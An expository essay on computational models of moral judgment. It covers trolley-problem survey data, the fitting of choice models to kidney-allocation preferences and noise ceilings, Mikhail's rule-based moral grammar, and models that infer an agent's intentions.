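# Computational models of moral reasoning and what they show about human ethical intuitions

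## What a computational model of moral judgment is

A computational model of moral judgment is a program or set of equations that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on it, such as "permissible" or "wrong". Researchers in psychology, philosophy, law and computer science build such models and compare their verdicts with people's verdicts on the same situation. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, posed the question behind much of this work, which is whether anyone could program a computer to make the moral judgments that people make intuitively. He thinks so, and has built a model from legal rules about harm to support his answer.

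Building a computational model of moral judgment raises questions about people at least as much as about engineering. The programmer has to state exactly which features of a situation people respond to, and people are poor at reporting this themselves.

### The three trolley cases

Most of the models eventually have to address the trolley problems, a small set of hypothetical emergencies. The philosopher Philippa Foot posed the first in 1967, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added the variants researchers now use most. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people online about three of these problems, in the following versions.

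In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people on the main track. A man nearby can flip a switch to send the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The side track does not rejoin the main one.

The Loop case differs only in that the side track curves back toward the five. If the man flips the switch, the boxcar hits the one person, which stops it before it reaches the five. If nobody were on the side track, diverting the boxcar would not save them.

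In the Footbridge case, the man stands on a bridge over the track next to a large person, and there is no switch. If he pushes this person off, the boxcar will hit the person and slow down, and the five will live. The man himself is too light to slow it.

On average across the 42 countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reported a far wider gap between Switch and Footbridge in an earlier web survey of some 5,000 participants. In that survey, 89% called it permissible to turn the train in a case much like Switch (the person deciding was a passenger on the train), and 11% called it permissible to push the man off the footbridge.

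To explain the gap between 11% and 51% on Footbridge, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point to the make-up of their sample (three quarters of those who gave personal details were men, and three quarters were under 32) and to other research that found acceptance of this kind of sacrifice had risen over recent decades. The questions also differed. Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was morally permissible, while the later survey asked what the man should do. That probably does not explain the gap, since "he should push" is if anything the stronger claim. The ranking of the cases looks robust, and a model ought to reproduce it, but the exact percentages depend a good deal on who answers and when.

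### Intuitions, and whether they are right

Few people reach these answers by applying a principle they could name. In his lecture slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail (2017) quotes participants in his early experiments who had approved of the switch and rejected the push. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." In the survey by Hauser and colleagues, most of those who had to justify their answers failed to give a reason that could account for them.

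A moral intuition is a judgment that an act is right or wrong that comes to mind without being consciously derived from a principle. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) includes a feeling of approval or disapproval in his definition, and contrasts intuition with moral reasoning, which is slow, effortful and at least partly conscious. He stresses that intuition is also a kind of cognition, not emotion as opposed to thought, and that people are aware of its result but not of the process that produces it. If there is such a process, a program might reproduce it, even though the people who go through it can't describe it.

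A program that matched people's moral judgments perfectly would correctly describe what people judge to be right, but whether turning the boxcar really is right is a separate, normative question. Haidt is careful to make only the descriptive claim, and he cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which people who followed their moral intuitions brought about poor or even disastrous results in public policy and public health.

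The two questions can also have different answers in practice. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a German commission, set up in 2016, that ruled on how self-driving cars should behave when saving one person means harming another. The commission prohibited the cars from taking the victims' ages into account, but surveys found that people typically preferred to spare the young. A program that favours the young would match public opinion and break the commission's rule, and neither fact shows whether the public or the commission is right.

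### What goes in, what happens to it, what comes out

Every model needs a description of the case in a form it can process, a procedure that works on this description, and an output that researchers can compare with a human answer. In a very simple model, the description is two numbers, the number of people the act saves (*s*) and the number it kills (*c*). The procedure checks whether *s* is greater than *c*, and the output is "permit" if it is and "forbid" otherwise.

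For Switch, the description is *s* = 5, *c* = 1. Five is more than one, so the model returns "permissible", as did 89% of the people in the 2007 survey. The description for Footbridge is the same, so the model again returns "permissible", but 89% of people disagree.

Making the rule stricter, say by requiring ten lives saved for each life lost, does not help, because the model then forbids the switch as well. No such adjustment can separate the two cases, because their descriptions are identical and a fixed procedure gives identical inputs the same output. A version that returned a percentage could do no better than 50% for both cases, missing each by 39 points. So the problem is in the description. People are responding to something in the story that the two numbers leave out, and the modeller can now look for it.

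Several differences between Footbridge and Switch could explain the wrong prediction. In Footbridge the victim's death is the means of saving the five, whereas in Switch it is a side effect. Many philosophers have thought this matters, citing the principle of double effect, which holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm used as a means is not. Footbridge also involves personal force, a shove. And as Hauser and colleagues point out, the push exposes the man to a new threat, whereas the switch only redirects an existing one. We can't tell from one wrong prediction which of these features is responsible. Loop helps because it combines features that Switch and Footbridge keep apart.

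| Case | Saved / killed | Rescue depends on the victim's body | Personal force | Chose sacrifice, 42-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 5 / 1 | no | no | 81% |
| Loop | 5 / 1 | yes | no | 72% |
| Footbridge | 5 / 1 | yes | yes | 51% |

Loop involves using the victim, as Footbridge does, but no personal force, as in Switch. Its answers fall between theirs, which suggests that both factors matter. Hauser and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with two further cases in which the agent only throws a switch. When the harm to the one person was the means of saving the five, 56% called the act permissible, compared with 72% when it was a side effect. That 16-point difference is real, but small next to the 78 points between turning the train and pushing the man. The distinction between means and side effect seems to explain only part of that larger gap.

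Someone still has to fill in the table, and an entry such as "rescue depends on the victim's body" requires a judgment about the story. Thomson considers a test for it: imagine that the one person vanished just before the agent acted, and ask whether the agent could still save the five. The agent could in Switch, but not in Loop or Footbridge. (Thomson still thinks the agent may turn the trolley in Loop, and concludes that "using a person" cannot be what separates the permissible cases from the others.) A program with a simple causal map of the scene could run this test by itself. If the researcher runs it in her head and types in the result, she adds some human moral understanding to the model by hand, and the model explains that much less. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, take the story in ordinary words. The researcher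 doesn't have to code the story for them, but whatever does the same job inside the network is hard to inspect.

A model's output needs to be defined as carefully as its input. The most common human response in this research is a permissibility judgment, in which people rate on a scale, or answer yes or no, whether an act is morally allowed. This differs from what people would do or expect others to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests language models with separate questions about cases in which someone witnesses an offence. The cases vary in how serious the offence is and how close the witness is to the offender. The questions are whether reporting the offence is right, what a person would do, and what the model itself would decide. A modeller would learn very little from comparing a model's answer to one of these questions with human answers to another.

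A model's score also depends on whether it has to predict the majority choice or the percentage of people who make it. In the 42-country averages, a bare majority chose to push in Footbridge. A scoring method that counted only majorities would therefore mark the lives-saved rule correct on all three cases, even though the rule can't explain the gap of 30 percentage points between Switch and Footbridge.

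### Which level a model describes

A better model could get all the answers right without working the way people think. A scheme from David Marr, who studied vision, shows why. He held that we can describe any system that processes information at three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers the problem the system solves, meaning which output belongs to which input and why. The middle level is the algorithm, which covers how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The lowest level is the physical mechanism that carries out those steps, in neurons or in silicon.

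Even the lives-saved rule allows for several algorithms. One person might count both groups and subtract, while another might pair off each person on the main track with a person on the side track and check whether anyone is left over. They would agree on every case, so an observer could not work out from their answers alone which method either of them used. Response times might help, since counting large groups takes longer. Brain activity would be evidence about the mechanism.

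A model supported only by its match with human answers can claim to describe only the top level. Many modellers aim for nothing more. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, explicitly emphasises that level, arguing that a good theory of moral thinking will often depend more on the problem to be solved than on the neural machinery. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) report that builders of Bayesian models, which treat thinking as the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence, likewise try to characterise what human inference achieves and leave the specific psychological processes aside. A cognitive model is a program or set of equations whose steps are meant to correspond to steps in human thinking, so it also needs evidence about those steps.

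The modest option has a drawback. Bechtel and Shagrir note that some readers of Marr take the top level to describe an idealised competence and leave actual performance to the levels below. Under that reading, a modeller can attribute any mismatch to inattention or a slip. Sometimes this will be correct, but without separate evidence of the slip, it makes the model impossible to refute.

### Three uses of a model

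Researchers build these models for different purposes, and what counts as success varies with the purpose.

One use of a computational model is as a theory of how people judge. Such a model should identify what people respond to, and cases that differ in a single feature, like the pair of switch cases above, are a good test of whether it does. Rival theories often agree on most cases, so a high overall score is weak evidence for any one of them. Stronger evidence comes from the cases on which they disagree.

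A model can also serve as a predictor. A hospital or company may only want to know what the public would say, and any procedure that forecasts new answers from the right population will do. The psychologist Molly Crockett (2016), in *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, lists better prediction and the discovery of hidden components of a decision as separate benefits of formal models, and a model can provide one without the other. Awad, Levine and colleagues observe that matching patterns in past judgments will not be enough when a new situation, such as rationing ventilators in an outbreak of an unknown disease, has no close precedent. They think a system then needs some of the principles behind the judgments.

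The last use is to simulate better reasoning than people manage. A recent example is *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), which places its model at Marr's top level. It defines an ideal agent that represents every affected being separately and follows the consequences of its actions without limit. The value of a course of action is the sum, over all future moments *t*, of γ<sup>*t*</sup>*U*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *U*<sub>*t*</sub> is total welfare at that moment and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later moments less weight. A real agent has to group beings together and can follow consequences for only a limited number of steps. Its "moral regret" is the value it loses because of these limits, compared with the ideal agent. *Bounded Morality* advises against training machines to copy human judgments, because the copy may include human limitations.

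A model of this sort can disagree with the public without being defective, and disagreement may even be its purpose. But its standard for better reasoning needs a defence, which surveys of agreement rates cannot provide. Kanwal and colleagues say that they do not argue for any particular values. Their framework can show that one strategy serves a given moral objective better than another with the same resources, but it cannot determine which objective to choose.

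A single project can shift from predicting people's moral judgments to correcting them. Awad, Levine and colleagues describe work on allocating donor kidneys in which researchers ask the public which features of a patient are morally relevant, collect choices between pairs of patients, and train a system to learn how much weight people give each feature. At this stage the system predicts choices, and researchers can test it against new ones. They may then modify the weights to reflect what people would choose if they were free of bias. Someone then has to argue that the modification is an improvement, because a closer fit to people's actual choices is no longer the test.

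A defender of the lives-saved rule can respond in the same way. The rule fails on Footbridge as a theory of human judgment, but its defender can reply that it was never meant as one, and that people who refuse to push are making a mistake. The percentage of people who refuse cannot refute this reply. Thomson instead argues that saving more lives shows only that an act produces more good overall, and that a person's rights can still make the act wrong. But much of her support for this comes from verdicts on cases, including one in which a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. Everybody she asked said the surgeon may not do this. Her argument therefore uses human intuitions as evidence on the normative question, and how much weight they deserve there is disputed.

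## How a model is fitted to human answers and tested

To use moral intuitions as evidence, researchers have to collect them in a form that a model can predict. A rating scale, say from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("permissible"), records how strongly a person holds a view, though two people may mean different things by a 5. A yes-or-no question avoids that problem but doesn't distinguish a firm no from a hesitant one. Many modellers prefer to have people choose between two options, as in the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars.

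Researchers centred on Duke University have used two-option choices to study people's judgements about which of two patients should get a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two such studies. In the first, participants saw pairs of fictional patients who differed in the decades of life they would gain from the transplant (0, 1 or 2), their number of child dependents (0, 1 or 2), their daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis (0, 2 or 4) and their past serious crimes (0, 1 or 2). The second used a different set of five features, including years on the waiting list. Unlike the Switch case, these choices do not include the option of doing nothing, so findings from one kind of question may not apply to the other.

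### From utilities to predicted choices

A typical model gives each patient a utility, a number that represents how good the participant thinks it would be for that patient to get the kidney. The term does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, since a utility can also reflect a patient's past misbehaviour, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The simplest version multiplies each feature of the patient by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are parameters, which the researcher sets by fitting the model to data.

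If the model said that people always choose the patient with the higher utility, a single contrary answer would refute it. People waver, so modellers turn the difference in utility into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*U*<sub>A</sub> − *U*<sub>B</sub>)))

When the two utilities are equal, the formula gives 50%. As A's advantage grows, the probability of choosing A rises towards 100%, and the parameter *b* controls how steeply. If A's utility is higher by 1, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50% with *b* = 0, 73% with *b* = 1 and 95% with *b* = 3. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call *b* the inverse temperature. When *b* is zero, choices are random, and as *b* grows without limit the person always takes the better option. Two people could share the same values and still differ in *b* because one of them answers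 more consistently.

Doubling every weight and halving *b* leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the product of *b* and the weights. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* models how people trade money against electric shocks. It resolves the ambiguity by requiring the weights on money and shocks to add up to 1, which leaves *b* free to measure consistency. Boerstler and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which has no separate *b*. Large weights in that model can therefore mean strong concerns or merely consistent answers, and only the ratios between a person's weights are safe to interpret.

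### Fitting, holding out and penalising

Suppose a person sees the same pair ten times and picks A eight times, and the model gives A a utility 1 higher than the other option's. The likelihood is the probability the model assigns to that exact series of answers, P(A)<sup>8</sup> × (1 − P(A))<sup>2</sup>. It is 0.0010 when *b* = 0 and 0.0015 when *b* = 3, and it peaks at 0.0067 when P(A) is 0.8, which requires *b* to be about 1.39. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses that value of *b*. With several weights and hundreds of different pairs, a computer searches in the same way for the parameters that make the person's actual answers most probable. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities because their product can be too small for it to represent.

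A high likelihood by itself is weak evidence for a model, because adding parameters nearly always raises it. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose. This model fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices. A held-out test guards against this by checking the model's predictions on answers the researcher did not use to fit it.

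Another safeguard is to penalise a model for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion scores a model as *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of answers and *L* the maximised likelihood. Lower scores are better. With 600 answers, an extra parameter adds about 6.4 points to the penalty, so it lowers the score only if it makes the observed answers at least 24 times as probable.

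Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, used a related score, which estimates how well a model would predict answers left out of the fitting. Their 68 participants chose whether one person should endure a long spell of pain or three or four people should each endure a shorter one. Sparing the one person usually meant more pain in total. The best-scoring model had a parameter for how much a participant cared about the worst-off person relative to the total pain. Versions that included only one of these concerns did worse by 2,144 and 3,439 points, with standard errors below 200. The model clearly outperformed those two versions, but the comparison can't rule out models that weren't tested.

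### Group averages and individual people

Zoh and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the predicted and observed proportions of choices that spared the one. Proportions are fairly easy to match. Participants spared the one in 59% of trials on average, and a model that predicted 59% for every trial would match that average exactly without accounting for anything that influenced their choices. The comparison of left-out answers is stronger evidence because it scores each choice separately.

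The kidney data show how badly an average can describe individuals. Boerstler and colleagues' participants split 53% to 47% on one pair of patients, but each person saw the pair many times and, on average, gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. So most participants had a fairly settled view, but they disagreed with each other. A model with one set of weights for everybody could predict about 53% of the answers to this pair, whereas a separate model for each person could in principle predict 86%.

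A larger kidney study found the same pattern. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted neural networks to individual participants and also trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on answers pooled from all of them. The pooled model made more errors, but pooling may not account for the whole gap, because GPT-2 is also a different kind of model and was trained on a smaller share of each person's answers. It did slightly worse on the most consistent participants than on some less consistent ones, probably because the consistent participants follow firm rules that differ from the average.

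### How people say they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public, who chose between patients in three pairs and talked through their reasons. Half of them applied a threshold or some other non-linear rule to a feature. One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether it happens to one child or two. Another looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that. Others awarded points for each feature in a patient's favour. Some thought dependents mattered only if they were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another.

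None of this fits well into a weighted sum with fixed weights. In a linear model, a second child adds exactly as much as the first, and a child counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. Yet when the interviewers described five strategies, many participants picked the weighted sum as the closest to their own. They could rank the features but not give precise weights.

Four of the twenty also changed their opinions as they spoke. One said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then ended up using them as a sign of quality of life.

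These accounts are a good source of hypotheses, but they aren't direct observations of the process. People may have no more insight into how they make kidney judgments than into how they make trolley judgments. A model built on the reported rules still has to predict new answers.

### Two mechanisms, the same answers

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The model first edits each feature by a rule learned from the person's answers, such as ignoring the feature or applying a threshold. It then adds up the edited values and compares the patients. The team fitted the model to each participant in the two Boerstler studies, using 70% of the person's answers and testing on the other 30%, and repeated the split twenty times. They did the same with simulated decision-makers, whose rules they wrote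 using the kinds of shortcuts that people describe in interviews.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (edit, then add) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage and linear models predict the real participants' choices about equally well. In the last column, where the right mechanism is known, the linear model has the wrong one and still predicts 85% of held-out choices. A score of 90% on real people is therefore weak evidence that they decide by weighing factors and adding them up.

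It is also weak evidence for the two-stage account. For one participant, Cousins and colleagues inferred a threshold from the fitted model, in which going from no dependents to one mattered a great deal and going from one to two hardly mattered. But the model's accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for the linear model, and both figures varied by four or five percentage points between splits of the data.

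A small example shows why such ties happen and how to break them. Let *d* be a patient's number of dependents and *y* the decades of life gained, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The linear model sets *U* = 3*d* + *y*. The threshold model sets *U* = 3 + *y* for a patient with any dependents and *U* = *y* for a patient with none. If only one patient has dependents, both models favour that patient. If the patients have the same number, both models rank them by decades of life gained. The models can differ only when one patient has two dependents, the other has one, and the patient with one would gain at least as much life. In randomly drawn pairs they favour different patients about 7% of the time, so an ordinary held-out test gives them almost the same score.

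In one case from that 7%, patient A has two dependents and would gain one decade, while patient B has one dependent and would gain two decades.

| Model | *U*<sub>A</sub> | *U*<sub>B</sub> | P(A) with *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7 | 5 | 88% |
| Threshold | 4 | 5 | 27% |

A few answers about a case on which rival models disagree help far more in choosing between them than the same number of answers about random cases. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the models before running an experiment to find such cases. If there are none, the experiment needs a new design, because no statistical comparison afterwards will be able to distinguish the models.

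### The noise ceiling

Revealing cases also tend to be hard, and people sometimes give different answers to the same hard case. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often this happens. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

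On the three pairs in each study that were meant to be easy, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the second study, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. People switched more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the choice formula predicts. The unusual answers took longer on average (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), so haste does not seem to be the cause.

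People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Suppose each of a person's answers to two-way choices matches their settled view with probability 0.9, independently each time. If the person answers the same question in two sessions, both answers match that view with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both depart from it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the two answers agree 82% of the time. A model that always predicts the settled view is right 90% of the time. No model can expect to do better, because predicting the opposite answer would be right only 10% of the time. This 90% limit is called the noise ceiling.

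The ceiling on a model's accuracy is higher than 82%. A model with 88% accuracy would predict this person's next answer better than the person's own last answer does, because the last answer may have been a slip, while a model fitted to many answers has averaged the slips out. If slips are independent and two sessions agree at a rate *a*, the ceiling is (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants switched between "should" and "should not" on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Under the same assumption, those rates imply ceilings from 96% down to 89%.

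The stability figures from the kidney studies need no such conversion, because they already count how often people gave their usual answer. They estimate the ceiling directly, though slightly too high. Someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would score 62% on average rather than 50%, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck.

Average stability over the six repeated pairs in the second study was 93%, and the best kidney model in the table was 90% accurate on held-out answers. If the repeated pairs were typical, only about three points would be left to explain. They may well not be, because Boerstler and colleagues chose three to be easy and three to be hard, whereas most of the test pairs were random. Still, a better theory probably would not raise accuracy from 90% to 99%.

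### Moral change or noise

The ceiling calculation counts every departure from the usual answer as a slip. Someone who chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five therefore scores 50% on the stability measure, the same as someone guessing at random would score in the long run. Yet a model that included the date of the change would predict every answer correctly.

To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often a person's models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. The models agreed about 80% of the time. The team then ran the same procedure on a simulated decision-maker who followed a fixed rule without error. Its models agreed only 88 to 89% of the time, because sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely. The participants' inconsistency therefore accounts for perhaps eight or nine points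 of the shortfall from full agreement.

Models of different people agreed 73 to 75% of the time, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprisingly close to the 80% agreement between models of the same person. The comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less sampling error.

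The 2026 study took up the question with more people. Of 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the analysis is confined to them. Patients now had eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers to these 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median twice, by how steady their answers were and by how steady their session-by-session models were. There were 147 people in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. (A split at the median always produces an unsteady half, so these numbers do not show how common instability is.)

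The steady group came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while the unsteady group's weights kept shifting. Individual neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one, and their errors on the unsteady group also tended to grow with time. This growth was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of significance for the second. Independent slips at a constant rate would produce the same error rate after one day or ten, so the growth suggests that something about these people's judgments drifted.

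It is harder to say whether the drift was *moral* change. A person who ends up considering only two features may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of reading eight lines about each patient, and the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle the question, even when researchers collect them over many days, and they want future studies to ask people for their reasons too.

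The reasons people give for their answers also need checking. The extended version of the paper, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), compares the importance participants said they gave each feature with its importance in their fitted models. The two differed most among the people with the steadiest answers, who reported using more features than their choices reflected.

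## Rules about harm and the inference of intentions

Mikhail built his model on a distrust of the reasons people give for their moral judgments. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) distinguishes the operative principles that produce a person's judgments from the express principles she gives when she tries to justify them. In three experiments, 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether various acts were permissible. They largely agreed in their judgments, but they offered widely differing principles and consistently failed to state the ones that Mikhail and colleagues think they were using. Many seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and by how a small change in a story's wording could shift them.

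The published account is one page long and gives no percentages, so "largely agreed" could mean anything from a clear majority to near unanimity. Hauser and colleagues later quantified the pattern in a web survey and found that it varied little with gender, age or education. Neither study shows that people unconsciously use Mikhail's principles. A person who can't state a principle did not consciously derive her answer from it, but any rule that fits her answers could still describe how she reached them. Mikhail responds by writing out the rules so fully that verdicts follow from them mechanically.

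### From a story to a tree of acts

Mikhail takes his inspiration from the linguist Noam Chomsky. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is badly formed without knowing the rule it breaks, and linguists work out the rules from such judgments. Mikhail treats judgments about whether an act is permissible the same way. He holds that they depend on how the hearer represents the act, not on the surface features of its description.

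The representation he proposes is a tree, an idea he takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who studied how people do one thing by doing another. In Switch, the man turns the boxcar by flipping the switch, and saves the five by turning the boxcar. These acts form the trunk, which runs from a bodily movement to a goal. Anything else the man causes along the way, such as the death of the person on the side track, is a branch.

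Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, describes the steps that turn a story into such a tree. The procedure picks out the relevant descriptions of what the agent does, puts the events in order of time, and identifies which events cause which. It then labels effects as bad, such as a death, or good, such as preventing one. Next it assigns intentions, presuming innocence by taking the good effect to be the agent's goal. It treats whatever leads causally to that goal as a means, and bad effects off this path as side effects. Last, it looks for legal wrongs in the tree and applies rules to them.

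*Universal moral grammar* derives the trolley verdicts from two legal rules. The first prohibits intentional battery, which is purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented. The second, double effect, works as a defence. In Mikhail's version, an otherwise forbidden act is permissible if the agent does not aim at the forbidden act itself, aims at the good effects and not the bad ones, does more good than harm, and has no better alternative.

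| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Man flips switch; boxcar leaves main track; boxcar hits the one | Man pushes person; boxcar hits person; boxcar slows |
| What saves the five | The change of track | The collision |
| Means | Flipping the switch, turning the boxcar | The push, the collision |
| Side effects | The collision, the death | The death |
| Battery | Known but not aimed at | Aimed at, as a means |
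| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The death is a side effect in both cases. The man on the bridge needs a heavy body to block the boxcar, and his plan would work just as well if the person he pushed survived. A rule that banned only intended killing would therefore permit the push. Mikhail avoids this result by treating battery as the relevant wrong, because the man intends the collision.

Mikhail needed several attempts to define battery. In *Any Animal Whatever*, a 2013 draft, he reports that his early work relied on a formula from the legal scholar William Prosser, roughly contact that the victim has not permitted and that no privilege excuses. He now thinks it left out two conditions, that the contact must be harmful and that it must come from an act, not a failure to act. The fuller definition has five elements: a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact,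 a harmful contact, no consent, and no privilege such as self-defence. A later legal text treats consent and privilege as separate defences, which suggests a two-stage program that first detects an apparent wrong and then searches for an excuse.

These details change what the model predicts. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May, 2014), a review of the experiments, describes two stories in which a man saves five people. In one he poisons an innocent person to do it, and in the other he withholds an antidote from someone who then dies. People consistently rate harm by action as worse than harm by omission, though sometimes only slightly. Under the corrected definition, only the poisoner commits battery. Consent explains why many people accept injuring a frail man by shoving him out of the path of a train, since he would presumably agree to it.

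Demont objects that definitions like this come from law books, while Mikhail's theory is about mental processes. If the concept of battery is innate, it is hard to say what would confirm that a child tacitly understands "express, implied or hypothetical consent". A defender can answer that the legal definition is only a hypothesis about the rule people use, and should be judged by its predictions. But Demont also points out that the theorist decides which judgments count as evidence of the underlying competence. If that choice depends on the theory, the theory's predictions will be trivially confirmed.

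Goldman's idea suggests an independent check on the trees, which would help with this worry. If people represent Footbridge as the table has it, they should accept that the man saved the five *by* causing the collision, or caused the collision *in order to* save them, and should reject both phrases for Switch. Watkins and Laham (2016), in *An investigation of the use of linguistic probes*, tested phrases of this kind on participants and found that the answers did not relate to moral judgments as the theory predicts. The trees may be real but not determine which sentences people accept. If so, the theory has lost its most direct test, and the main evidence for a tree is again the moral judgment it is supposed to explain.

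### How far the analogy with language goes

Mikhail and his colleagues extend the comparison with grammar by proposing that the operative principles develop from an innate faculty, since adults can't state the principles and so can't teach them to children explicitly. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. People learn many rules that nobody states to them, including the rules that distinguish French from English, which are not innate. To establish innateness, Mikhail would have to show that children's experience contains too little information for them to learn the principles. Trolley surveys of adults cannot test this, because it depends on what children hear and see.

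The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob question the analogy between moral intuitions and grammar. According to the Paris seminar report *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), they accept that moral intuitions have an automatic, inaccessible and biologically determined component, but hold that these intuitions also interact deeply with a person's system of beliefs, which depends on her place in society. Grammar seems to be different, because a listener can tell that a sentence is well formed whether or not she believes it, and whatever her politics. Whether she thinks a harm is permissible, however, may well depend on what she believes about the victim, the agent's authority and what people in that position owe each other.

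Mikhail could reply that social beliefs can change how the hearer represents an act without changing the rules, since his theory holds that a judgment depends on that representation. Two people might both accept the ban on battery but disagree about whether a parent has a privilege to smack a child. *Universal moral grammar* also presents the moral faculty as analogous to the language faculty only "in some respects" and describes the evidence for it as mixed and inconclusive.

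The reply saves the rules but weakens the grammar. If beliefs settle what counts as consent, harm and privilege, then much of the verdict depends on them, and the grammar cannot predict it until someone has described those beliefs. This is easy to miss in trolley stories, which involve anonymous strangers, so social beliefs make little difference. The grammar therefore looks strongest in the cases where Dupoux and Jacob's objection applies least. The rules for judging harm could still be right, whether or not anything in the mind resembles a grammar.

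### Computing an intention

The rules depend on the distinction between means and side effects, which Mikhail's procedure draws by presuming that the agent has good intentions. Demont finds this presumption highly problematic because some agents intend harm. In the trolley problem, the procedure assigns the same act tree to someone who flips the switch because he hates the man on the side track as to someone who wants to save the five people.

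In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) replace the presumption with a calculation. They represent the agent's situation as an influence diagram, a chart with nodes for choices, states of the world and utilities, and arrows that show what depends on what. The agent's best plan, written σ\*, is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

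Two definitions separate what the agent intends from what he merely foresees. The *best foreseen outcome* is the outcome ζ that maximises *U*(ζ) × P(ζ | σ\*), the result of following the plan that best combines utility and probability. It includes everything the agent can optimistically expect to happen, wanted or not. A set of nodes, with the values they take in that outcome, is an *intention* if deleting it from the diagram changes the best plan and deleting any smaller set does not.

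For example, in Switch, suppose saving the five is worth 5 to the agent, killing the one is worth −1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the effort of throwing the switch is worth −0.1. Throwing it is then worth 3.9 in total, so he throws it. If the program deletes the nodes for the one person, throwing the switch is worth 4.9 and he still throws it, so the death is a side effect. If the program deletes the nodes for the five instead, throwing the switch is worth −1.1 and he would leave it alone, so he intends to save the five.

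In Loop, the diagram has separate nodes for hitting the one person and for killing him. Deleting the death leaves the plan unchanged, but if the collision is deleted, the boxcar rolls on into the five, so throwing the switch would achieve nothing and the agent would not throw it. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Mikhail gets the same result by focusing on battery, and the procedure resembles Thomson's test of imagining that the one person vanished.

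A researcher still has to draw the diagram, and the result depends on how she draws it. If she had used a single node for "hit and killed", the killing in Loop would have counted as intended.

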